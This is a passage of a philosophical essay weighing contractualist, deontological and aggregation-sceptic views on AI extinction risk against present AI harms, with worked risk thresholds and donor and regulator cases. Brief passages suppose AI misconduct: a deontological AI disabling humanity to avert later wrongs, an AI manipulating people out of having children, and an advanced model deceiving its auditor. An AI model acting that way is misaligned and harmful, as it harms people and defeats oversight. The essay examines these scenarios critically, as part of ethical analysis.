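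Their reply shows that a contractualist could give possible people a complaint, but it doesn't show that the complaint would ever outweigh existing people's reasons. A couple who don't want a child may have strong reasons, including their health, their money and how they want to spend the next 20 years. Beard and Kaczmarek say that a possible person's claim to exist need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit. If it is weaker, the couple's reasons can outweigh it. A trillion other possible children make no difference, because contractualists compare claims one at a time. Contractualists could therefore still allow everyone to stop having children.

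### What future people's complaints could achieve

The launch case shows how little the number of future people matters to a contractualist. For summed expected years, counting the 100,000 future people whom a failed launch would prevent cut the tolerable risk to about one in 4,000. Now give each of them, with 80 years to lose, a full complaint. Judged ex ante, each would lose 80*p* expected years from a launch, while the 79-year-old's complaint against holding back is 20 − 21*p*. The launch is permissible when

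80*p* ≤ 20 − 21*p*, that is, when *p* ≤ 20/101 ≈ 19.8%.

Judged ex post, imposing the risk is permissible when 80*p* ≤ 20(1 − *p*), which gives a limit of 20%. Without the future people, the limits were 39.6% and 25%, so their complaints make contractualism more cautious. But a single future person would lower the limits as far as 100,000 do. In a real case, the ex ante complaints would be much weaker, because any particular possible person would be extremely unlikely to be born even without extinction.

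Curran puts the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people can complain just as living people can. She also holds the size of the future population fixed, so her argument concerns people who will exist whatever we do, rather than people whose existence extinction would prevent. Even so, their complaints are weak, because each effort to improve the far future makes only a tiny difference to any one person's prospects. Such efforts resemble the pill in her case where we can either protect 100 million people from a tiny risk of a fatal disease by giving them all a pill, or treat Arthur, who is almost certain to die without help. An ex ante contractualist treats Arthur, because nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong as his. An ex post contractualist does the same if the disease will strike either everyone or no one.

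She recognizes that this reasoning might discredit contractualism instead. In another of her cases, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either pay for engineering work that would protect the city or save one dying patient, Donald. Contractualism seems to favor saving Donald, but most people would expect the government to protect the city.

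Curran responds by assessing whole programmes rather than single projects. If a government protected 10,000 such cities with independent risks, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one volcano erupted and the work saved lives. Some people would then have an ex post complaint almost as strong as Donald's. She doubts that anyone could assemble enough projects against long-run catastrophes to get the same result, because each one changes the odds so little. She also admits that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives would still leave its beneficiaries with heavily discounted complaints, and that a useless project could pass the test by joining a good programme.

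Curran's argument depends on our having little control over the far future. A donor who can lower the risk of extinction by one in a million has little control, but a developer who launches at a 10% risk changes everyone's prospects a great deal. If the unborn had complaints, each could complain of losing eight expected years to the launch, more than the six a 20-year-old would lose. The developer therefore cannot cite weak control over the future as a defence, and whether the launch wrongs the unborn depends on whether they have complaints at all.

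### Valuing humanity without counting lives

Without adding up future happiness, someone can still think that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths of everyone alive. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two answers to why we should ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. As Fanciullo explains in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Frick likens humanity to wonders of nature and great works of art.

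A person who values a cathedral wants it to remain standing, but doesn't think the world should contain as many cathedrals as possible. If humanity is valuable in the same way, the war that kills 99% of people damages something precious, while the war that kills everyone destroys it. Frick can therefore explain why the last 1% of deaths is special without relying on the complaints of people who never exist. But as Beard and Kaczmarek note, his explanation makes extinction wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole rather than for any individual. A contractualist who accepts his reason has to give up Scanlon's ban on impersonal reasons.

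Humanity's final value also leaves open how much worse the last step is. Few people would kill ten tourists to save a cathedral, and it is unclear how many deaths the survival of humanity could justify. It is also unclear how much we should spend to prevent extinction. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if we are confident that humanity's survival is good, we may need to know how good it is to decide how much weight extinction risk deserves. A longtermist can answer that its value rises with the number of future lives, but on the cathedral model we have no reason to expect 100 times as many future people to make humanity 100 times as valuable.

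Whether an AI that killed everyone would end humanity depends on what "humanity" means. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns complains that philosophers don't agree on this. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Greaves and MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. The AI might meet either definition. If its own existence were happy, someone who counts future lives could conclude that there was no loss beyond the eight billion murders, or even that there was a gain. Frick's view can still recognize a further loss, because replacing a cathedral with a better building doesn't preserve the cathedral. But it loses this advantage if what matters about humanity is reason or culture, which an AI might carry on.

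Samuel Scheffler, who argued that our activities depend on humanity having a future, also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People who love singing, friendship or jokes therefore have a reason to regret the end of humanity, since all of these would end with it. Contractualists can accept these reasons more easily than Frick's because they belong to people now alive. But a singer's wish that singing should continue is a much weaker complaint than her complaint against being killed, so it doesn't change contractualists' verdict on an AI catastrophe that would kill her anyway. It affects their verdict only when humanity ends without anyone being killed, and they must then weigh it against the reasons of people who don't want children.

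### Could deontology favour extinction?

Some rights views may go further and treat the end of humanity as desirable. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, asks whether an AI that followed deontological principles would be safe, and argues that several familiar versions would not be. One such principle is that moral reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. It explains why a doctor may not kill one patient to save another, though killing one might be permissible to save a million. Applied to having children, it gives this argument:

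1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. An act that harms is wrong unless it does vastly more good than harm.
4. For the child, the good in her life will probably not be vastly greater than the bad.
5. So having a child is wrong.

Benatar reaches the same conclusion from the claim that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's argument doesn't depend on that claim, since it applies even to lives that contain more good than bad. He adds that contractualists and rights theorists can reach the conclusion by appealing to consent, because parents expose a child to serious harms that she cannot agree to beforehand.

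This creates a problem for anyone who condemns AI developers by giving extra weight to harm. In the launch case, counting harm three times as heavily as benefit lowered the ex post limit to 10%. Suppose a child will have 60 good years and 25 bad ones. With the same weight, her bad years count as 75 and outweigh the good ones, which implies that her parents should not have her. One could avoid this by subtracting the bad years from the good ones before applying any weight, which leaves 35 good years and no harm to multiply. But a developer may do the same subtraction for each 20-year-old, and then no weight on harm brings the ex ante limit below 25%.

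The best solution is to distinguish people who already exist from people who don't. A failed launch makes the 20-year-old worse off than she would have been, and the developer could have asked her first. A child would not have existed without being born, so her birth does not make her worse off. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't explain why it is surely wrong to create a child whose life will be nothing but pain, since she isn't made worse off either. So a deontologist needs a separate principle against creating miserable lives, one that doesn't also rule out creating ordinary ones.

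D'Alessandro discusses a stronger argument, by Mogensen and MacAskill, that we should do almost nothing. Nearly everything we do changes who will be born, and so helps to cause all the harms in those people's lives. If we do nothing, other people will still suffer, but we will only have allowed it. D'Alessandro thinks Charlotte Unruh has answered this argument. On her view, causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. A launch at a 10% risk raises people's risk of death, so the developer cannot use her answer to excuse it.

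None of this makes it permissible to kill everyone. A person who thinks that having children is wrong because it harms the children has an even stronger reason not to kill people who are already alive. Most deontologists also think their rules forbid each person from doing wrong herself but don't require her to minimise wrongdoing by others. D'Alessandro worries that an AI that expects people to use it to create enormous numbers of new beings might disable humanity now, to avoid committing what it regards as a much greater wrong later. Some philosophers accept that we may violate a few rights to avoid violating many more ourselves. This risk is a good reason not to rely on deontology to make AI safe, but it doesn't justify a human developer in launching a system that might kill everyone.

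He also says that people who defend these principles aren't necessarily committed to welcoming extinction. Most would take such a conclusion as evidence that they had stated the principle wrongly. So his argument leaves the wrongness claim intact, but it is a problem for safety advocates who expect every view that condemns killing eight billion people to count the absence of later generations as a further loss.

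D'Alessandro is less convincing about the non-aggregative view of John Taurek, who denied that many deaths are worse than one. D'Alessandro says that if Taurek's followers had to choose between extinction and the death of half the population, a lottery weighted by numbers would give extinction a one in three chance. But the people in that half would also die if humanity went extinct. Saving the other half therefore makes nobody worse off, so even someone who refuses to count lives has no reason to hold a lottery.

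### Shelters and slow endings

Which precautions are worth taking depends partly on whether extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths of everyone alive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill everyone, and a government can afford one of two projects. Shelters would keep 80 million people alive through the catastrophe, who would then rebuild. Better testing would lower the chance of the catastrophe from 10% to 9.8%. If 100 trillion future lives depend on humanity's survival, the average benefits are as follows:

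| | Living people saved | Future people who get to live |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| Better testing | 16 million | 200 billion |

Testing would save twice as many people now alive as shelters would, so anyone who counts only those lives should choose testing. If future lives count too, shelters are better by about fifty to one. Frick's view also gives a strong reason to build shelters, since they would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 100%, while testing would raise it only to 90.2%. But he would have to decide whether that justifies letting eight million more people die on average.

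Contractualists disagree about whether to choose shelters or testing. If a lottery allocates places in the shelters, building them raises each person's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, while testing raises it by 0.2, so ex ante contractualism favors testing. Ex post contractualism favors shelters because they give a 10% chance that somebody survives who would otherwise have died. That reason doesn't depend on future generations, and it would apply equally to a shelter with room for one person.

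The views also disagree about a gradual end. Suppose people come to prefer the company of AI systems to raising families, and each generation is half the size of the one before. Starting from eight billion, it would take about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, to reach one person. A longtermist would regret this almost as much as everyone being killed at once, because it prevents nearly as many future lives. Frick would see the loss of something irreplaceable. An equivalence theorist would ask how the last generations lived, including whether they were lonely and who looked after them in old age. She would find nothing wrong if they were content and had chosen freely.

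If an AI had persuaded people not to have children, it would be hard to establish how freely they had chosen. An AI far better at persuasion than any human might never need to lie or threaten. D'Alessandro points out that a choice can be voluntary in some sense and still be tragic, as when someone commits suicide under social pressure. Someone who sees no further loss in extinction could still object that the AI had manipulated people into giving up children they would otherwise have wanted, but the same objection would apply if it had manipulated only one couple.

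## Ranking extinction risk against present harms from AI

The ranking claim is that rights, priority and justice views would all put an AI catastrophe ahead of present harms. A government choosing between shelters and better testing has already decided to spend money on preventing or surviving such a catastrophe, when it could have spent that money on hospital patients or on compensating families whom faulty software had accused of fraud. Torres granted in 2023 that extinction would kill marginalised people too but still rejected this ranking, so a defender of the claim needs a further argument.

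### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even people who deny that we must always produce the best outcome should put the far future first in many decisions about money and careers. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Ordinary moral rules give way when enough is at stake. For instance, we should lie to a murderer if ten people will otherwise die. The far future may contain so many people that any decision affecting it has enormous stakes, so in those decisions we ought to do whatever is best for the far future.

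Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument to choices that violate nobody's serious rights and require only a moderate sacrifice from the person choosing, so they don't claim that high stakes would justify an atrocity. A donor's choice between a hospital and AI research seems to meet these conditions, since neither has a right to her money.

Heikkinen replies that it matters how the stakes are divided among people. The murderer's claim not to be deceived is much weaker than each victim's claim to live, so even someone who compares claims one at a time would lie. But anyone who rejects aggregation would refuse to let one person die to prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe, however large the total harm. The case of lying to the murderer therefore doesn't support adding up small claims, as longtermists need to do.

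Greaves and MacAskill think this objection proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, would improve any other person's prospects only very slightly, yet at least some of these people have a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that on milder non-aggregative views, small benefits count when nothing weightier competes with them, so a citizen should vote unless voting means leaving someone to die. This answer works for the voter, but the soldier is a harder case because his own life competes with the tiny benefit to each of his compatriots. A non-aggregationist could assess the army as a whole, which makes a large difference to everyone, rather than each soldier separately. But then she should also judge AI safety by what a whole society could achieve, which may be far more than one donor can.

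Longtermists and non-aggregationists disagree about two of Heikkinen's examples. In the first, Lisa must spend a $1 million bequest on medical care in the United States. She can fund either one patient's life-saving treatment or a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over several centuries. In the second, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would hand cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work on AI has a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Longtermists favour the foundation and the institute, while non-aggregationists favour the dying patient and the poor households.

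Heikkinen thinks preventing extinction resembles both options longtermists favour. If coming into existence benefits a person at all, it benefits her less than escaping extreme poverty would, so humanity's survival, like Lisa's foundation, would give moderate benefits to a great many people. Preventing extinction is also a long shot, like Sarah's donation to the institute. But the comparison with the foundation covers only future people. Someone alive today would lose her life in an AI catastrophe, which is as bad for her as dying of a disease, so the strength of her claim depends mainly on probability.

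A footnote weakens Heikkinen's conclusion about Sarah. Frick lets overall well-being override the strongest individual claim when the difference is large enough. Heikkinen therefore stipulates that the AI donation has the higher expected value, "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount", so that a view like Frick's still favors the poor households. Longtermists think the margin is overwhelming, and if they are right, Frick's view might favor the AI donation.

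One can also dispute how much is at stake. *High risk, low reward* argues that, on a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average, compared with 99 if the chance is 1%. People who think the risk is high may therefore have to accept that there is less future to protect, unless they expect the danger to pass once somebody learns to control AI.

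### Ten patients or 100 million citizens

Curran describes a philanthropist choosing between two ways to save lives. He can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average, about 40 more than the treatment.

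Curran holds that sceptics about aggregation should choose the patients. She applies this both to people who never add claims up and to those who add up only claims that are serious enough, whether they judge the choice ex ante or ex post.

Ex ante, each patient stands to gain almost everything, while each citizen's chance of survival improves by one in two million. For a citizen with 60 years to live, that is about 16 minutes of expected life. Someone who compares claims in pairs must therefore choose the patients, even if the country had a billion inhabitants.

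The milder views add up only claims that are relevant to the strongest one. Curran proposes a sacrifice test for relevance, drawing on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. You may care more about your own life and health than a stranger's, but you may not let him die to spare yourself a headache. So a claim against a smaller harm is relevant to a claim against a greater one only if you may refuse to suffer the smaller harm to save someone else from the greater. Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses to help, there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him. He ought to cross anyway, so claims against very small risks of death are not relevant to claims against large ones. On this test, the citizens' claims are not relevant to a patient's, and 100 million of them cannot outweigh the claim of a single patient.

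The ex post approach, which considers the people who will actually die, would favour the research if each citizen's risk were independent. About 100 citizens would then die without the research and about 50 with it. The philanthropist could truthfully tell the patients that he was letting them die to save about 50 others, whose complaints would be almost as strong as theirs. Even someone who never adds up different people's claims could follow Scanlon and let the extra people on the larger side break the tie.

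But an AI catastrophe would kill everybody in the country or nobody, so the research could never save exactly 50 people. When a danger strikes all or none, the ex post discount applies to every complaint. Each citizen therefore has one two-millionth of a full complaint, the same as ex ante. If the philanthropist treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result.

Testing for relevance before discounting might rescue the citizens' claims, since one death is surely relevant to another. Curran replies that the islander's undiscounted complaint would then rule out air travel again.

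Curran's conclusion is controversial among people who work on aggregation. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* argues that we should sometimes remove a small risk from many people rather than save a few from certain harm, and that the ex ante view gives identified victims too much priority. Steuwer, in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues that people who combine ex post claims with limited aggregation face a dilemma. Curran's own volcano case raises a similar doubt, and she suggests that there may be no moral theory that both requires us to save the man on the railway track and lets us attend to catastrophic risks.

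Prioritarians don't share her scepticism about aggregation, and many of them would fund the research. Suppose survival is worth 100 units to everyone and death zero. If we take the square root of the value of each person's outcome, the research beats the treatment by five to one, as on a simple count of lives. If we instead take the square root of each person's expected value, the patients get extra weight because they expect to die. Treating them then adds 100 to the weighted sum, but the research adds about 250. A weighting that favours the worst off more strongly could reverse the result. So a critic of expected value who appeals to the worst off may have to fund the research, while one who rejects aggregation would fund the treatment.

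Curran's argument favours people who face severe and likely harm, whatever its cause, so it doesn't put AI's present harms first either. The patients in her argument are dying, and most victims of biased software are not, so a person who compares claims one at a time has to rank the patients above most of those victims. A family whom a tax authority has pushed into poverty has a strong claim. But if an algorithm shows ten million people slightly worse job advertisements, each of them has a weak claim, and a non-aggregationist can't add those claims up.

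### Contractualism and malaria nets

*If contractualism, then AMF*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, compares work on extinction with the Against Malaria Foundation, a leading charity for the global poor that distributes bednets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author assume ex ante contractualism. In one example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives on average, and helping Amy saves half a life, but her claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs, so she probably comes first. Fischer and his co-author still allow some adding up of claims, so 1,000 people with a 49% risk can outweigh one person with a 50% risk.

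They use the common assumption that efforts to prevent extinction might lower the risk by one in 10,000. For a person with 60 years to live, that is worth about 2.2 days. A reader who criticised the analysis online supposed that a bednet lowers a recipient's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth about 66 days to someone with the same life expectancy. (The reader later said that this would hold only for unusually vulnerable people.)

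On these figures, the recipient of a net has a claim 30 times as strong as that of a person whom the AI work protects, compared with about two million times in Curran's case. A ratio of 30 could easily reverse. If a safety programme lowered everyone's risk by one percentage point, each person would gain over three times as much from it as from a net. Rethink Priorities concedes that preventing extinction from AI beats work on poverty, even for a contractualist, if extinction is probable enough and we can do enough about it. But the danger must threaten people alive now, because any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist. Fischer and his co-author doubt that most people believe both that the risk is that high and that they can reduce it that much.

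They make a possible exception for fates worse than death. Lowering one person's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% may be more important than lowering another's chance of dying from 20% to 10%. But an AI would have to go wrong in a very specific way to torture people, and they think it would be hard to justify neglecting a child with malaria because of such a remote danger.

Several readers objected that the argument doesn't even support bednets. Suppose Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her unless we spend $1 billion to cure it. The same money would buy about 330 million nets at $3 each and might save hundreds of thousands of lives. But no recipient's claim is nearly as strong as Mary's, so a strict contractualist must cure Mary. In another reader's example, one missile will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and a second will kill 1,000 people at random from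 the populations of large cities. If we can shoot down only one, an ex ante contractualist must save Bob, because each city dweller is unlikely to be among the thousand. A third reader worried that nobody would work on climate change if everyone reasoned like this, but someone replied that the charity would run out of people who needed nets before that happened.

Fischer considered the missile problem bad but not fatal, because he thinks every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. He wanted to show only that donors who give contractualism some credence probably shouldn't spend everything on preventing extinction. He also welcomed a suggestion that small risks of death could be relevant to large ones, which would let the claims of people who would receive nets add up against Mary's. This supports the case for nets but weakens the case against AI safety. If every risk of death counts,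 the claims of the 100 million citizens in Curran's example outweigh those of the ten patients. A contractualist who favors nets over Mary's cure but ignores a one-in-10,000 reduction in extinction risk needs a cutoff between 0.01% and 0.3%, and it is hard to see what would justify one there.

Rethink Priorities also asks whether claims of repair come before claims of need. Bill has thrown a rock through Ann's window out of malice, and he can either fix the window or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonising death. Fischer and his co-author find it plausible that he should save Carl. The case gives us a reason to doubt that every claim of repair comes first, but it gives safety advocates little help, because Carl will certainly die unless Bill acts. If Bill could lower Carl's risk of death by only one in two million, he should fix the window. Similarly, a tax authority that owes compensation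 to families may not withhold it to fund a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

### When an act removes a large risk

Some people who worry about AI put the danger at 10% or more. Suppose the philanthropist's money would remove a 10% risk of death from each of the 100 million citizens, saving ten million lives on average. Strict one-by-one comparison still favours the ten patients, because each of them faces almost certain death, while each citizen faces only a 10% risk.

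The result hardly changes if the catastrophe would kill the patients too. At a risk of *p*, treatment raises each patient's chance of survival from zero to 1 − *p*, while the research raises every other citizen's chance by *p*. Strict comparison therefore favours the patients until the risk reaches 50%. There is good reason to reject strict comparison, because at 49% it would require the philanthropist to treat ten people and leave the whole country, including those ten, with a 49% chance of dying.

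Curran's sacrifice test gives a more sensible answer. Harry must accept a tiny risk to save the choking child, but he could plausibly refuse if he had a 10% chance of dying on the road, so a 10% risk of death passes the test. Passing is only a necessary condition for relevance, so it doesn't prove that the citizens' claims count, but it removes Curran's main reason for ignoring them. If the claims do count in proportion to their strength, 101 people each facing a 10% risk are enough to outweigh ten certain deaths.

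| Cut in each citizen's risk | Lives saved on average | Strict comparison | Adding up claims that pass the sacrifice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | 50 | Patients | Patients |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | Patients | Unclear |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | Patients | Probably the citizens |
| 1 in 10 | 10 million | Patients | The citizens |

A sharp cutoff would have strange effects. If claims counted only when the risk was at least one in 1,000, saving ten patients would take priority over a project that saved 99,900 people on average, because each person's claim would be just below the cutoff. A project that saved 100,000 on average would meet the cutoff and outweigh the ten patients by 10,000 to one. A non-aggregationist could instead make claims lose weight gradually as the risk falls. But if very weak claims kept any weight, enough of them would together outweigh a life, which is the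 result she wanted to avoid.

The first column gives the reduction in risk that the money buys, which may be much smaller than the risk itself. A donor who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone may still be able to lower that chance by only one in two million. Even if she is right about the danger, that doesn't move her donation down the table. To persuade a non-aggregationist to fund her cause, she has to show that the work would lower each person's risk of death by a large amount.

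### Developer, regulator and donor

A developer about to launch a dangerous system, or a regulator with the power to stop him, can greatly change everyone's risk, but a donor usually can't. Suppose the launch carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and the donor faces Curran's choice.

| | Effect on each person's risk of death | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cancels the launch | Falls by 10 percentage points | Profits, and the benefits of a successful launch |
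| Regulator blocks the launch | Falls by 10 percentage points | The same, plus some officials' time |
| Donor funds the research | Falls by 0.00005 percentage points | The lives of ten patients |

The wrongness claim applies to the developer. If launching would wrong people, he must not launch, and he doesn't need to rank this duty against the needs of people whom AI is harming now. He also can't make up for the launch by doing good elsewhere, just as a man who plays Russian roulette on his neighbour can't excuse it with a gift to a hospital. In the published version of her paper, Curran limits her conclusion to arguments from beneficence, or doing good for others. A duty not to endanger people is not a duty of beneficence, so the developer can't cite the ten patients in his own defence.

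The regulator doesn't impose the risk, but she has a stronger duty than a donor to prevent it. The state claims authority over the developer and forbids his potential victims from stopping him by force, so it owes them protection in return. She must still count the benefits of a launch, which in the launch case were large enough for several views to permit a 10% risk. But if the launch would wrong people, the existence of other victims of AI gives her no reason to allow it, because she can block it without closing a hospital.

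A regulator with 100 inspectors may have to rank her tasks. If 20 can check the few companies that build the most advanced models, the other 80 can examine the software that welfare offices and hospitals use. If each job needs all 100, she has to choose, and knowing that launching a model would be wrong doesn't tell her which job comes first. She also needs to know how much the inspectors would lower the risk and how badly the existing software is hurting people.

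A state can also be the wrongdoer, as the Dutch tax authority was when it accused innocent families. Its duty to stop was like the developer's duty not to launch. The authority had to stop even if its officials could have done more good by working on something else. A rights view thus condemns both the reckless launch and the false accusations, without ranking them.

The donor has wronged nobody and can't help everyone, so she can condemn the launch and still pay for the ten patients. If her money could instead fund a lawsuit that was likely to stop the launch, donating it would have nearly the same effect as the regulator's order, and on the milder non-aggregative views the people at risk might then come before the patients. Her ranking depends on what her money can achieve, but the developer is equally guilty in both cases.

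### Whether urgent harms come first

Critics of the 2023 statement on extinction risk also made an argument that doesn't depend on aggregation. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They believed most signatories expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. Existing systems, by contrast, were already causing concentrated harm and would worsen inequality, and governments and companies could use them to undermine freedom. They also expected people misusing AI to cause serious disasters much sooner than AI acting on its own would.

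The point about concentrated harm should appeal to non-aggregationists. The point about timing is weaker, because urgency depends on when we have to act, which may be long before the harm occurs. Suppose a system that could kill everyone is ten years away, and it would take eight years to negotiate a treaty and train the inspectors to enforce it. Governments would then have to begin within two years.

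The timing argument also relies on a forecast from May 2023 that later developments have made less secure. Häggström and *Humanity in the Age of AI* still disagreed about the danger in 2025, but in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused parts of their training. Lazar and colleagues had written that industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. Pausing some training for a few weeks falls far short of that, and companies can pause for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Still, it is harder now than in 2023 to say that serious precautions can wait for a breakthrough nobody can foresee.

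Critics can no longer rank extinction risk second just by assuming that it is remote. Present harms are still as urgent as before. A family in poverty because of a false accusation needs its money back now, however soon more dangerous systems arrive.

Lazar and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the date, asking why we should trust ourselves to deal with future AI if we won't do the hard work of dealing with the AI we have. A regulator who can't get a tax office to explain its software is unlikely to get a company to hand over an unreleased model. This is a reason to begin with present harms, but a safety advocate could accept it, because part of the reason is that dealing with present harms is practice for the larger danger.

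### Measures that serve both aims

Lazar and colleagues call for institutions that reduce existing risks and leave us better prepared for new ones. Suppose an office that audits welfare and hospital software would cost $70 million a year, and so would an office that tests advanced models for catastrophic dangers. If $40 million of each budget would pay for lawyers and computer scientists whom the two could share, a joint office would cost $100 million instead of $140 million. A government with $100 million to spend could then address both dangers, instead of having to rank them and fund only one office.

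Work on present harms and work on extinction risk overlap only in part. A legal power to inspect systems before release would help with both, as would protection for employees who report problems. But the tests are very different. An auditor can use patient records to check whether software gives equally ill Black and white patients the same care, while no comparable records exist for extinction. Häggström also fears that an advanced model might try to deceive its auditor, which a triage program won't do. Some necessary work serves only one of the two goals, such as refunding the Dutch families or researching how to control superintelligence.

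Other measures would serve one aim but set back the other. If a licence to build advanced AI cost $500 million, fewer companies might compete to build it, but those that did would have more of the concentrated power that Lazar and colleagues fear. Publishing a model in full would let outsiders study it for bias but also let anyone remove its safeguards.

A donor who rejects aggregation can support a joint measure without changing her view. She can justify the joint office to hospital patients by what it does for them, without weighing a tiny cut in extinction risk against their claims. If two offices would protect the patients equally well and one would also make a catastrophe less likely, she should fund that one, and a prioritarian should agree. But if that office would save ten fewer patients than the other, she faces Curran's choice again.
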